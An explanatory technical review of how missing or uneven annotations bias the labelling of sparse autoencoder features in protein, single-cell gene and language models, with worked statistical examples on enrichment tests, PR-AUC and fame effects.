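Silberg and colleagues also tested their features on unannotated metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in places such as soil or seawater. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) activated on consistently similar structures, which allowed the pipeline to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to known ones. This gives some reason to think that names based on reviewed proteins still apply elsewhere for those 615 features. For the others this remains an assumption, though some may track short sequence patterns or chemical properties that a structural comparison wouldn't detect.

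### Labels computed from structure

Language models can describe every feature, even when database labels are missing. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder whose 16,384 features all have descriptions by GPT-5. But Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) point out in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* that such descriptions depend on existing literature about the proteins. They instead compute labels from the protein's shape, so every residue has one.

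For each feature in an autoencoder for ESM-2, they take up to 500 of the proteins that activate it most and look up their AlphaFold-predicted structures. They describe the 21-residue stretch around each position with 44 numbers. Most of these measure how the protein's backbone bends and twists and how many other parts of the protein lie nearby, and a few give the rough mix of amino acids. They then train a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active, defined as an activation in the top fifth of its nonzero values.

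Setlur and colleagues test whether the prediction beats chance by shuffling the active positions within each protein 100 times and comparing the real score with the shuffled scores. They correct for testing 10,240 features. The shares of all features in the table's last row are the first row multiplied by the second-to-last row.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a significant match to local geometry | 84% | 93% | 94% |
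| Features with a significant match to InterPro labels on residues | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Share of geometric matches with a PR-AUC of at least 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| The same, as a share of all features | 4% | 17% | 8% |

PR-AUC is roughly the classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A typical feature is active on about 1% of residues, so random guessing scores about 0.01. A classifier that scores 0.05 does five times better, and with thousands of residues, that difference can easily be statistically significant. Yet on average, about 19 of every 20 residues it picks out are inactive. Between 82% and 95% of the geometric matches score below 0.3, so for most features geometry is only a clue to the explanation. Setlur and colleagues recognize this and focus on the matches above 0.3.

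The shuffling may also make the test too easy to pass. Active residues often sit next to each other, and neighbouring residues have similar geometry because their 21-residue stretches overlap. Two such smooth patterns can line up over a whole region by chance, but this rarely happens in the shuffled data because shuffling scatters the active residues. Setlur and colleagues retrained the classifier on the shuffled data for layer 4 to check whether fitting it had inflated the results, and the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. That check doesn't address chance matches between smooth patterns.

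Setlur and colleagues score each InterPro residue label using only the proteins that have that label somewhere. Activity in any other protein therefore can't lower the score, whether the label is missing there or the activity is a genuine false positive. A feature active throughout a domain in 60 labelled proteins, and on similar regions in 600 proteins from other families, would score the same as a feature active only in the 60. The difference between 42–68% and 84–94% therefore doesn't measure how many labels InterPro is missing. The two methods also use different concepts and scores, and the geometric method fits a flexible classifier to each feature while the database method picks a single label.

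Computed labels have no gaps, but they can be wrong, and the errors may affect the same neglected proteins. AlphaFold relies on groups of related sequences, so it has less information about a protein with few known relatives, and its predictions for metagenomic proteins are less confident. For seven proteins with experimental structures, using those structures instead of AlphaFold's predictions changed the PR-AUC by at most about 0.03. This is reassuring about AlphaFold's accuracy for those proteins, but researchers had studied them closely enough to determine their structures, so the result may not apply to neglected proteins.

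Setlur and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 50,000 metagenomic families without retraining them. Depending on the layer, 169 to 420 of the 10,240 features had a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on the sequences that activated them. Silberg and colleagues found a similar number, 615, by comparing structures, although the criteria differ. Both studies suggest that a few hundred features respond to the same structure in unannotated proteins as in reviewed ones.

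Geometry can also separate features that share a database label. Four features in layer 4 match the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each is active on a different part of an example protein. However, geometric labels describe shape, not what a region binds or does, so an analyst still needs zinc-binding records to check whether a feature tracks zinc binding.

### Complete and incomplete labels on the same model

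Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, scored features from Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. For each concept they took the feature with the highest F1 in each of 21 layers:

| Type of concept | Where the labels come from | Mean F1 of the best features |
|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid identity | The sequence | 0.84 |
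| Secondary structure, such as helices | Computed from predicted structures | 0.67 |
| Function | Swiss-Prot records | 0.21 |

The scores fall as the labels become less complete, as they would if missing labels were the cause, but other causes could produce the same order. Amino-acid identity is part of the model's input, so it should be easy to represent. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, which destroys what it has learned, autoencoders still found hundreds of amino-acid features but none for Swiss-Prot's biological concepts. One function may also be split across several features. And secondary structure scores lower than amino-acid identity even though both have a label for every residue, so missing labels can't explain that part of the difference.

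F1 also depends on how rare the concept is. Suppose all labels are complete, and a feature is active on 80% of the residues that have a concept and 1% of those that don't. F1 is 0.80 if the concept applies to 5% of residues, as a typical amino acid does, but 0.14 if it applies to 0.1%, as many binding sites do. A gap as large as the one between 0.84 and 0.21 can therefore arise with no labels missing.

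A better comparison keeps the concept fixed and changes only the source of the labels. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), an earlier study of the same model, does this for helices and strands. It compares Swiss-Prot's labels, which come from experiments and cover few proteins, with labels from DSSP, a program that finds helices and strands in a three-dimensional structure. The model's activations are identical in both cases, and each source is scored at the layer where it does best:

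| | F1 with Swiss-Prot labels | F1 with DSSP labels | Share of Swiss-Prot false positives that DSSP labels positive | Share of all unannotated residues that DSSP labels positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.41 | 0.85 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.33 | 0.83 | 61% | 10% |

Unlike the Nudix case, these figures give an error rate, because they cover the false positives in 99 proteins and DSSP can show whether each one is in a real helix. If half of the residues identified as helices had no Swiss-Prot label, precision would appear to be 50%, but if 90% of those unlabeled residues were in real helices, it would actually be 95%. The last column gives a baseline, since unannotated residues chosen at random, without using the model's activations, would be in helices 36% of the time.

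The DSSP labels came from AlphaFold's structures, and Boltz-1 could have predicted helices in different places. But using Boltz-1's own predicted structures changed the helix score by only 0.06 to 0.08, compared with a difference of 0.44 between the label sources. Missing labels therefore explain most of the low helix score. They explain less of the strand errors, since 39% of the apparent false positives are not strands under DSSP either.

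This is the most direct measurement of the problem in protein models, but the 90% doesn't necessarily apply to features in general. The study measures how well helices can be read from the model's activations, which may contain more information than a single feature. Helices are also common. For a rare concept such as a catalytic site, nearly all unlabelled residues lack it, so an apparent false positive is more likely to be a real error.

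Both *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* and *RumiFold* describe scores against incomplete annotations as lower bounds. This is true of precision if the recorded positives are correct, but not always of F1. In the earlier example with 40 domains, the feature that missed every unrecorded copy had a recorded F1 of 1 and a true F1 of 0.86. A feature that responds mainly to well-studied proteins can therefore look better than it is.

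### Comparing residues of the same kind

Amino-acid identity has complete labels and high scores, so it can make a feature's other associations look stronger than they are. One feature in Jedryszek and Crook's study is active on the histidine of the HRD motif, a three-residue pattern found in enzymes called kinases. The motif is 4,516 times as common where the feature is active as among all residues. But the feature is active only on histidines, and every HRD motif contains one, so much of this enrichment comes from the amino acid alone.

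Jedryszek and Crook therefore compare the histidines where the feature is active with other histidines. The enrichment falls to 114-fold, about a fortieth of the original figure, because about one in 40 residues is a histidine. The association with the motif is still very strong, and the feature is active at 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data.

Other descriptions were less accurate. A language model had described one feature as active on "Pro at structural boundaries", where Pro is the amino acid proline. But the feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, and those prolines were no more likely than others to be at a boundary. Across 17 features, every claim about the amino acid was supported, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its surroundings were.

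Matching residues by amino acid removes the effect of the amino acid, but not necessarily the effect of missing labels. The HRD motif is visible in the sequence, so its labels are complete. Labels for zinc-binding sites depend on Swiss-Prot records, which can be incomplete. Histidines and cysteines usually hold the zinc. For each of four features, the histidines and cysteines where the feature was active were 6 to 13 times as likely as the others to be on a recorded zinc site. If curators have recorded the same share of zinc sites among the active residues as among the others, the missing labels don't change this ratio. If curators have mostly recorded familiar types of site, and the features respond to those types, the ratio is too high.

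Some claims had no matching annotations, most often because the data didn't record which residues lie in a membrane. Jedryszek and Crook listed these claims as unscored instead of counting them as failures.

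## How do missing annotations affect gene enrichment tests on features?

Programs can find a protein's helices from its structure but can't list everything a gene does, so researchers who explain features in models of gene activity depend on databases of gene functions. They usually search these databases with an enrichment test, which compares a feature's top genes with a background set. Gaps in the database can distort both sides of the comparison.

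### How the test works

Suppose a functional category has 200 recorded members among 20,000 genes, and 3 of the 20 genes that most strongly activate a feature belong to it. The category makes up 15% of the top genes and 1% of the background set, so its fold enrichment is 15. In Fisher's exact test, the probability of drawing at least 3 members by chance is

p = Σ C(200, j) × C(19,800, 20 − j) / C(20,000, 20), summed over j from 3 to 20

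Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b genes from a. The result is about 0.001.

Now suppose that only 12,000 of the genes are annotated, which in this setting means that they belong to at least one category in the database, and that the software drops the other 8,000. The category keeps its 200 recorded members, so its share of the background rises from 1% to 1.67%. Its share of the top genes depends on how many of those 20 are annotated:

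| Annotated genes in the top 20 | Category's share of them | Fold enrichment after dropping | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3/20 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3/12 | 15 | 0.0009 |
| 6 | 3/6 | 30 | 0.00009 |

In general, let k of a feature's n top genes belong to a category that has K members among N background genes, and let m of the top genes and M of the background genes be annotated. Fold enrichment is (k/n)/(K/N) before dropping and (k/m)/(K/M) afterwards, so

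fold enrichment after / fold enrichment before = (M/N) / (m/n)

Dropping unannotated genes multiplies fold enrichment by the share of background genes that are annotated, divided by the share of top genes that are annotated. In the example, 60% of background genes are annotated, so this factor is 0.6 if all the top genes are annotated, 1 if 60% are, and 2 if 30% are.

Since k and K cancel, the factor is the same for every category, and a feature's categories keep their order by fold enrichment. But the factor differs between features, and it can determine whether a feature gets a name at all. Suppose the database has 5,000 categories, and a feature's best one contains 5 of its top 20 genes, with all 20 annotated. If no other category comes close to significance, p must be below 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001 to survive the correction for multiple tests. It is 0.0000013 on the full background and 0.000015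 after dropping the unannotated genes, so the feature gets a name only with the full background.

### Which genes belong in the background?

The background should include only genes that could have reached the top list. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, report that an experiment measuring gene activity typically detects 12,000 to 20,000 of the 78,000 genes in a standard human catalogue. In their example from leukaemia cells, 207 pathways were significant against a background of detected genes. Using all annotated genes instead added 601 more, which they count as false positives.

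The genes active in a cell are concentrated in certain categories, so almost any list of active genes looks enriched compared with the whole genome. Suppose a cell uses half of the 20,000 genes, including 190 of the 200 genes in one category. A random 20 of the active genes would then have an average fold enrichment of 1.9 against the whole genome. With the wrong background, some cancer-related gene sets were significant in all 100 of Bora and colleagues' simulations. An analyst studying a model's features in cancer cells might find such a result convincing.

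Published studies rarely include enough detail to rule this out. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) found descriptions of an appropriate background for only 8 of 197 analyses. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* accepts the whole genome as a background when no better one is easy to define, but advises researchers to always report their choice.

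Unannotated genes can activate a feature as strongly as any other gene. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, therefore argue for keeping them. They found that 9 of 15 popular tools drop these genes, at least by default.

To measure the effect, they tested seven human datasets against nine gene-set libraries using clusterProfiler, one of the tools that drop unannotated genes. Their workaround was to add the whole background to the library as one extra gene set, so that every gene had at least one annotation. The number of significant sets then rose by 31% to 94%, except in one dataset, where significant Gene Ontology terms went from 8 to 54. They also calculated the intersection over union of the significant sets before and after the change:

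| Library | Overlap of results |
|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 0.20 |
| KEGG | 0.48 |
| Cell markers | 0.76 |
| GTRD (transcription factor targets) | 0.77 |

Libraries that covered fewer genes generally had less overlap, and large gene sets were affected most. This fits the ratio above, because large sets tend to have modest fold enrichments, and a factor of 0.7 matters more to a fold enrichment of 1.4 than to one of 15.

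Ziemann and colleagues say that dropping unannotated genes causes enrichment to be underestimated. By the same ratio, this is true only when the top genes are better annotated than the background. Their results suggest that the top genes usually were better annotated when they were chosen because their activity changed in an experiment, but the top genes for a neural feature may not be. If a feature responds mainly to little-studied genes, dropping the unannotated ones makes its enrichment look stronger.

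Their simulation doesn't settle which treatment is more accurate. They created 200 random gene sets, altered the activity of the genes in 5% of the sets, and checked which sets the test recovered. Keeping unannotated genes raised recall by 2.9% and lowered precision by 1.3%. But the simulated sets had no missing members, so an unannotated gene belonged to none of them and was correctly counted as a negative.

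### Should unannotated genes stay?

With real databases, the answer depends on where the missing members are. Let a be the share of the category's true members among the top genes that curators have recorded, and b the same share among all genes. By the formula for recorded precision derived earlier,

fold enrichment on the full background = true fold enrichment × a/b

Using the full background gives the right answer if curators have recorded the category equally well among the top genes and elsewhere. Dropping unannotated genes gives the right answer if a/b equals (m/n)/(M/N), meaning that coverage of this category is proportional to overall annotation coverage.

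The top genes of the feature with only 6 annotated genes in its top 20 have half the usual coverage. If curators were also half as likely to record this category for these genes when it applies, the true fold enrichment is 30, and the 15 calculated with the full background is too low. If the category comes from a screen that tested every gene equally, 15 is correct, and dropping the unannotated genes doubles it. Equal testing is plausible for some annotations, such as a protein's location in the cell, which large experiments often measure. Under-recording is more plausible for functions that curators collect from papers on individual genes.

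Dropping unannotated genes also gives some of the most impressive scores to features about which the database holds the least information. The fold enrichment of 30, for example, comes from three of six annotated genes, while the other 14 could have any function. Reporting m alongside the fold enrichment would make this visible. A name that passes the cutoff with and without dropping doesn't depend on the choice.

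Neither treatment helps with a gene that has some annotations but lacks the relevant one, because the gene stays in the analysis and counts as a negative.

Short lists also worsen an error in how some tools correct for multiple tests. Ziemann and colleagues found that 5 of the 15 tools count only the categories that share at least one gene with the top list, although checking a category and finding no overlap is also a test. The effect grew as they shortened the lists from 2,000 genes to 125, and a feature's top 20 is much shorter. If 5,000 categories had 18 genes each, the median size in their Gene Ontology library, only about 90 would share a gene with a random top 20. A tool with this error would correct for about 90 tests instead of 5,000. Ziemann and colleagues also advise caution when the overlap is three genes or fewer, as in the example at the start of this section.

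### Why heavily annotated genes make everything look enriched

Annotated genes also differ in how many functions are recorded for them. Some have two and others have more than a thousand, and each recorded function gives a gene another chance to match a category.

A simple count shows the effect. For every category in the database, count the top genes that belong to it, and add up the counts. The total equals the number of annotations that the top genes have between them. Dividing it by the total expected by chance gives

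total overlap / expected total overlap = average annotations per top gene / average annotations per background gene

Fisher's exact test assumes that every gene is equally likely to be in a feature's top list. If heavily annotated genes are more likely to be in it, the test can give low p-values for the categories they belong to, whatever the feature tracks. Suppose the top genes belong to 40 categories each on average, and background genes to 10. The overlaps are then, on average, four times what chance would produce. For a category that contains 10% of all genes, chance predicts 2 members in a top 20. Four times as many is 8, which gives p ≈ 0.0004.

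Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, ranked genes by a multifunctionality score, which is roughly a gene's number of Gene Ontology terms, with each term weighted by 1/(genes with the term × genes without it). They used this single ranking to predict the members of 10,127 gene groups. Its average AUC was 0.90, so a random group member outranked a random non-member 90% of the time, even though the ranking contained no information about any particular function.

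This result is circular, as Gillis and Pavlidis point out, because they built the list from the annotations it predicts. Their test on independent data is stronger evidence. In that test, a standard algorithm that predicts gene functions from a network of protein interactions scored 0.70, while ranking proteins only by their number of interaction partners scored 0.63. Much of the algorithm's apparent success could therefore come from assigning more functions to genes that already had many.

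Genes whose activity follows that of many other genes tend to have more annotations, though the correlation is modest (0.28). In a model trained on gene activity, a feature that responds to broadly co-active genes may therefore match many categories without tracking any of them. Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether the top genes on their list really have more functions or have only been studied more, but the effect on the test is the same because these genes match more categories either way.

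*Annotation Enrichment Analysis* (2012) reports that Fisher's exact test produces false positives for this reason, and that many published gene lists contain large numbers of heavily annotated genes. It recommends an alternative test, especially for lists with significantly more or fewer annotations than expected by chance. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* describes a simpler check: repeat the analysis without the most multifunctional genes and see which categories remain significant. This check works better for lists of several hundred genes than for a feature's top 20, where real matches would often fail too. In the first example, removing one of the three category members raises p from 0.001 to about 0.015.

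### Weighting genes by how much is recorded about them

An analyst can also keep heavily annotated genes and change the null hypothesis so that they are expected to appear more often. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method of this kind, GOseq, for a different bias. RNA-seq experiments collect more RNA fragments from long genes, which makes changes in those genes' activity easier to detect. As a result, categories full of long genes look enriched.

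GOseq corrects enrichment tests for gene length. The analyst first lists the genes whose activity changed, then fits a smooth curve that gives the probability that a gene of a given length is on the list. A computer then draws many random lists of the same size, choosing genes with the probabilities from the curve. For each gene category, p is the share of random lists that contain at least as many members of the category as the real list. In data from prostate cancer cells, 8 of the 25 most significant categories dropped out of the top 25 after the correction.

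To adapt this to features, we can replace "activity changed" with "among the feature's top genes" and gene length with the number of annotations. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 genes are heavily annotated, and they supply 10 of a feature's top 20. Each is then nine times as likely as any other gene to be in the top 20. If half of a category's 200 members are heavily annotated, we should expect 0.56 members in the top 20, instead of the 0.2 expected if every gene were equally likely to appear. If 3 members appear, the fold enrichment is 5.4 instead of 15, and p rises from 0.001 to about 0.017.

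Dropping unannotated genes is a crude version of the same correction. If the curve has only two levels, one for annotated and one for unannotated genes, the weighted fold enrichments are exactly the 9, 15 and 30 in the first table. A finer curve also distinguishes a gene with two annotations from one with a thousand.

*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* is a precedent for using such weights to counter uneven annotation. It tested groups of connected genes for shared functions. Because both the groups and the databases favoured some kinds of gene, it replaced Fisher's exact test with a fast approximation from GOseq, which gives all genes in a category one average weight and all other genes another. Young and colleagues recommend random draws instead when weights vary widely, as weights based on annotation counts would.

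A curve fitted to only a feature's top 20 genes is very noisy, so an analyst would have to use a longer list or pool features that behave alike. GOseq also forces its curve to rise, which makes sense for gene length but not for a feature that activates most strongly on neglected genes.

The more serious problem is overcorrection. Young and colleagues warn that GOseq also removes any real biological trend with gene length, though they doubt that a large one exists. This defence is much weaker for annotation counts. The genes that control cell division are well studied, so a feature that tracks cell division will have heavily annotated top genes, and the weights will remove part of this real signal along with the bias. Young and colleagues faced a similar problem when they corrected for the total number of fragments, which depends on a gene's activity as well as its length. More than half of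 the significant categories changed, and only one stayed in the top ten. They say that whether to make this second correction depends on the research question.

Weighting by the number of publications might be somewhat safer, since it measures more directly how much attention researchers have given each gene, but that attention also depends on the gene's biology. No weighting can recover a function that nobody has recorded for any of the top genes.

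Ziemann and colleagues recommend tests that use the whole ranking of genes, when one exists, instead of a list of genes that pass a cut-off. In lung cancer data reduced from 37 patients to 5, a ranking test found a median of 73% of the pathways it had found in the full data, compared with 42% for a list-based test. For a feature, genes can be ranked by their average activation, though a sparse feature may be inactive on most genes and leave them tied.

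Ranking alone doesn't remove the bias from heavily annotated genes. In *pyPAGE*, Bakulin, Teyssier and colleagues (2024) simulated gene sets in which certain genes were especially likely to appear in any given set. A popular ranking test lost 18% to 30% of its PR-AUC, while their own method was largely unaffected. Their method measures how much information a gene's membership in a set gives about its activity, given how many sets the gene belongs to. It also accepts graded values, so it could take activations directly. But the simulation added artificial memberships, so it shows that the method resists spurious annotations and doesn't show whether it compensates for missing ones.

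### The Geneformer and scGPT atlases

Kendiukhov ran the basic test on a large scale on two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. He compared each feature's top 20 genes with five databases, which cover biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and the targets of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off).

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
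| Active features | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with at least one significant match | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |
| Range across layers | 45.4% to 58.6% | 28.7% to 33.9% |
| Cells used to train the autoencoders | 2,000 from one cell line, K562 | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's lower rate may come from how it represents gene activity. The cells also differ, so different genes can reach a top 20, and the gap of 21 percentage points can't be attributed to the models alone.

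He doesn't state which background set he used. If it was the whole genome, some of the matches only show that the top genes are active in these cells. If it was only annotated genes, some features may have lost a match and others gained one. A useful baseline would be the share of random sets of 20 active genes that match at least one category. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 52.4% reflects what the features track. Geneformer's explained features average about eight significant matches each. Related categories and overlapping databases would produce many of these, but heavily annotated genes would add to them.

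Some of the atlas's conclusions rely on the match rate as a measure of biological content. In the first layer, 59.6% of the features that last three layers or fewer have a match, but 3.7% of the few that last longer do. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer instead of carrying it in persistent features. He may be right, but persistent features would also have few matches if they responded to genes that nobody has studied. Counting the annotations of their top genes would help tell these explanations apart. Missing annotations could also explain why middle layers have fewer matches, which he suggests is because their computations are more abstract.

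Every cell in the scGPT data has a recorded type, so the cell type labels don't have the gaps that gene annotations do. In layer 7, 99.0% of the features are associated with at least one of 56 cell types, while only 32.4% match a gene function. This shows that a feature without a matching gene function can still respond to something recognizable. The difference between the percentages doesn't measure how many gene annotations are missing, because a test on thousands of cells can detect much weaker associations than a test on 20 genes.

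### What are the unexplained features?

Kendiukhov examined the 8,540 unexplained features in four of Geneformer's layers. He first grouped those with similar top genes, reasoning that several features were unlikely to share top genes by chance. Only 2% to 3% formed groups. Some of these groups involved ribosomal proteins and the assembly of mitochondrial complexes. Both are well documented, so missing annotations seem unlikely to explain why those features had no match.

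His second test, described earlier, used groups of co-active features that were too broad to tell us much about most features. The exceptions are more informative. Combining his counts for the four layers gives:

| | Explained features | Unexplained features |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,822 | 8,540 |
| Outside every group | 38 (0.4%) | 236 (2.8%) |

Unexplained features were about seven times as likely as explained ones to belong to no group, as we would expect if some unexplained features were noise. But fewer than 3% of them belonged to no group.

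He also switched off individual features and checked whether the model's predictions changed most for the genes in the feature's matched category. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for those genes as for others. This supports the names, but he tested only 50 features with many matches, and the method doesn't work for a feature without a matched category.

### Are the most connected features unexplained?

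Studying only well-annotated features can leave out important parts of a model. An earlier study by Kendiukhov traced the effects of only 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the most annotations. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), he traced all 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5 that were active often enough to test. He switched each one off in 20 cells and counted the features in three later layers whose activation changed substantially. He found 1,393,850 of these connections between features, an average of 343 for each feature switched off.

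Of the 20 features with the most connections, 8 were unexplained, including the third most connected, which had 1,951. A study limited to explained features would have missed all eight, which is good evidence against choosing features by annotation if the aim is to find those most important to the model.

Of the 20 most connected features, 8 are unexplained. We would expect about 9 in a random 20, since 46.2% of all 4,065 features are unexplained, so this count is not evidence that highly connected features are unusually likely to be unexplained. Kendiukhov writes that the 40% of top features without an annotation "contrasts sharply" with the overall annotation rate of 53.8%, but he is comparing the share without annotations to the share with them. The annotation rate among the top features is 60%. He also concludes that unexplained hubs dominate the network, although 12 of the top 20 are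 explained.

A sample of 20 features gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 20 runs from 19% to 64%. Kendiukhov's own comparison found no significant difference in annotation between the top 20 or top 100 features and the rest. This is consistent with annotation and connectedness being unrelated, and if they are, selecting features by annotation is a poor way to find hubs.

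The rate also depends on the method used to match features with functions. The atlas used the 20 genes with the highest average activation. The circuit study used the 50 genes whose representations in the model were closest to the feature's direction, and it used only three of the five databases. The two methods could therefore disagree about whether a feature is explained.

A feature can also have a match and still be poorly explained. The fifth most connected feature is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", although K562 is a leukaemia cell line and the experiment had nothing to do with herpes. The feature presumably responds to genes that have other functions in uninfected cells but are listed in the database's herpes pathway because researchers have studied them in connection with the virus.

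There is some evidence that unexplained features affect what the model predicts. Kendiukhov strengthened 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells, 7 of them unexplained, and measured whether the predictions for immature cells moved towards those for mature ones. The predictions moved this way in every cell tested for the three features in the last layer, two of which were unexplained. The shifts were very small, about 0.001 to 0.002 on a scale based on cosine similarity, so their direction is more informative than their size.

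## Where does the bias enter explanations of language-model features?

Researchers have measured part of the bias in protein models by scoring the same activations against complete and incomplete labels. None of the language-model studies discussed here makes this comparison, so we can't use them to determine how many explanations are wrong because annotations are missing. They do show where the bias could enter, and several measure effects of fame that could produce it.

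Researchers may explain one of these features by comparing it with recorded facts about the people, places and works that a text mentions, or with metadata about the whole document, such as its date or language. They may also ask another language model to describe the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

### How researchers choose people and places

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through the Llama 2 models and fitted a linear model to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. They took the places in their world dataset from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and removed those with fewer than 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, which left 39,585 places. For the largest model, the predictions explained 91% of the variance in location.

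Another of their datasets came from New York City's list of points of interest, which includes schools, churches and public housing. The predictions explained only 36% here. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a poor result because most of these places are obscure, but locating a school within a city also requires finer distinctions than locating a city on a world map. The 91% therefore applies to places that people read about, and would probably be lower for an unfiltered sample.

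*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to locate an attribute inside a model, avoids missing attributes because every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. It covers five types of entity (named people, named places, verbs, objects and occupations). To test a feature for "continent", Huang and colleagues replace the feature's value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

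Huang and colleagues kept only the entities that their test model, Llama 2 7B, answered questions about most accurately. This left 800 of 3,552 cities, and 2,800 of 6,828 entities overall. The filter made sense because they wanted to study why models succeed, but it creates a problem that ordinary databases don't have. The model's answers determine which entities stay in the data, and those answers depend on its activations.

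Suppose a feature is active on 300 of 1,000 French cities, and the model correctly names the country for 90% of those 300 but only 20% of the other 700. Keeping only the cities with correct answers leaves 270 where the feature is active and 140 where it is not, so its recall rises from 30% to 66%. RAVEL's scores measure the effects of interventions, not recall, but an analyst who used the same filter to name features would face this bias.

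RAVEL is now part of *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the RAVEL test only to autoencoders for Gemma models, because SAEBench's default entities and prompts are specific to Gemma 2 2B. RAVEL scores from SAEBench therefore cover a fixed list of entities, and features may behave differently on others.

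### Features for known entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model recognizes a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked two Gemma 2 models about each one's recorded attributes. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that, for all four types of entity, were active on a large share of one group and a small share of the other.

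Language models can have features for known and unknown entities, and these features affect what the model does. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the model refuse nearly every question about a set of unknown entities. That feature was also active on 53% of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, compared with 6% for the known-entity feature.

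Missing attributes could still affect which entities count as known. Ferrando and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for entities with few recorded attributes, or any matching by popularity. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each attribute of a film right, independently of the others:

| Recorded attributes | Known | Unknown | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 6 | 58% | 12% | 30% |

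The model recalls facts about both films equally well, but the film with more recorded attributes is over six times as likely to count as known. If famous films have more recorded attributes, a feature that separates known films from unknown ones may partly track fame.

Later work has found that models respond strongly to fame. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds recognition features by comparing known names such as Harry Potter with invented ones such as Jaime Vasquez. That comparison leaves out real but obscure people. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studies four Polish language models using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

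A simple measure of how concentrated a model's activity is across its neurons separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. Brzezinka also trained linear classifiers to separate famous names from invented ones in one group and tested them on the other groups, where their average AUC was 0.92 to 0.99. A signal for fame is therefore easy to find in these models, and much of it is the same for footballers and poets.

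However, a model can recognize a famous name without knowing much about the person. The smallest model separated the famous athletes from the others almost perfectly, but under a strict standard it answered fully correctly about none of the 42, and the largest model did so for only 19. A feature that seems to indicate that a model can recall facts about someone may therefore only indicate that the name was common in its training data. Brzezinka measured whole layers instead of individual autoencoder features, so this is only a possibility for the features that Ferrando and colleagues found.

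### How familiarity can look like an award

Suppose an analyst wants to explain a feature that depends only on how familiar a name is. It is active on 90% of famous people and 10% of obscure ones, whether or not they have won an award. The analyst's database covers 1,000 famous and 9,000 obscure people, and 20% of each group have won an award. It records the awards of 90% of the famous winners and 10% of the obscure ones, and the analyst counts anyone without a recorded award as a non-winner.

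| | Active people with a recorded award | Inactive people with a recorded award |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 162 of 900 (18%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Obscure | 18 of 900 (2%) | 162 of 8,100 (2%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 180 of 8,200 (2.2%) |

In this example, the feature has nothing to do with awards, and awards are no more common among famous people. But famous people activate the feature more often, and their awards are more likely to be recorded. Recorded awards are therefore more than four times as common among people who activate the feature, which makes it look like an award feature. The difference disappears when we compare people who are equally famous.

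Awards also make people famous, so there would be an association even with complete records. Professions can cause the same confusion. Most astronauts in a database have had a lot written about them, and most accountants haven't, so a familiarity feature could look like an astronaut feature.

### Comparing people who are equally famous

To test whether a feature tracks an award, an analyst can pair each winner with a non-winner from the same profession who has about as many Wikipedia page views. The analyst then puts both names in the same sentence and counts how often the winner activates the feature more strongly, counting a tie as half. A feature that responds only to familiarity should score about 50%, while a perfect award feature would score 100%.

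Pairing obscure winners with famous non-winners gives an even clearer test, because the two explanations predict opposite results. An award feature should respond more to the winners and a familiarity feature more to the non-winners.

The names should also have similar lengths. In Brzezinka's data, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of up to 0.68. The wording of the question matters too. His classifiers did worse on cities mainly because he had phrased that question differently.

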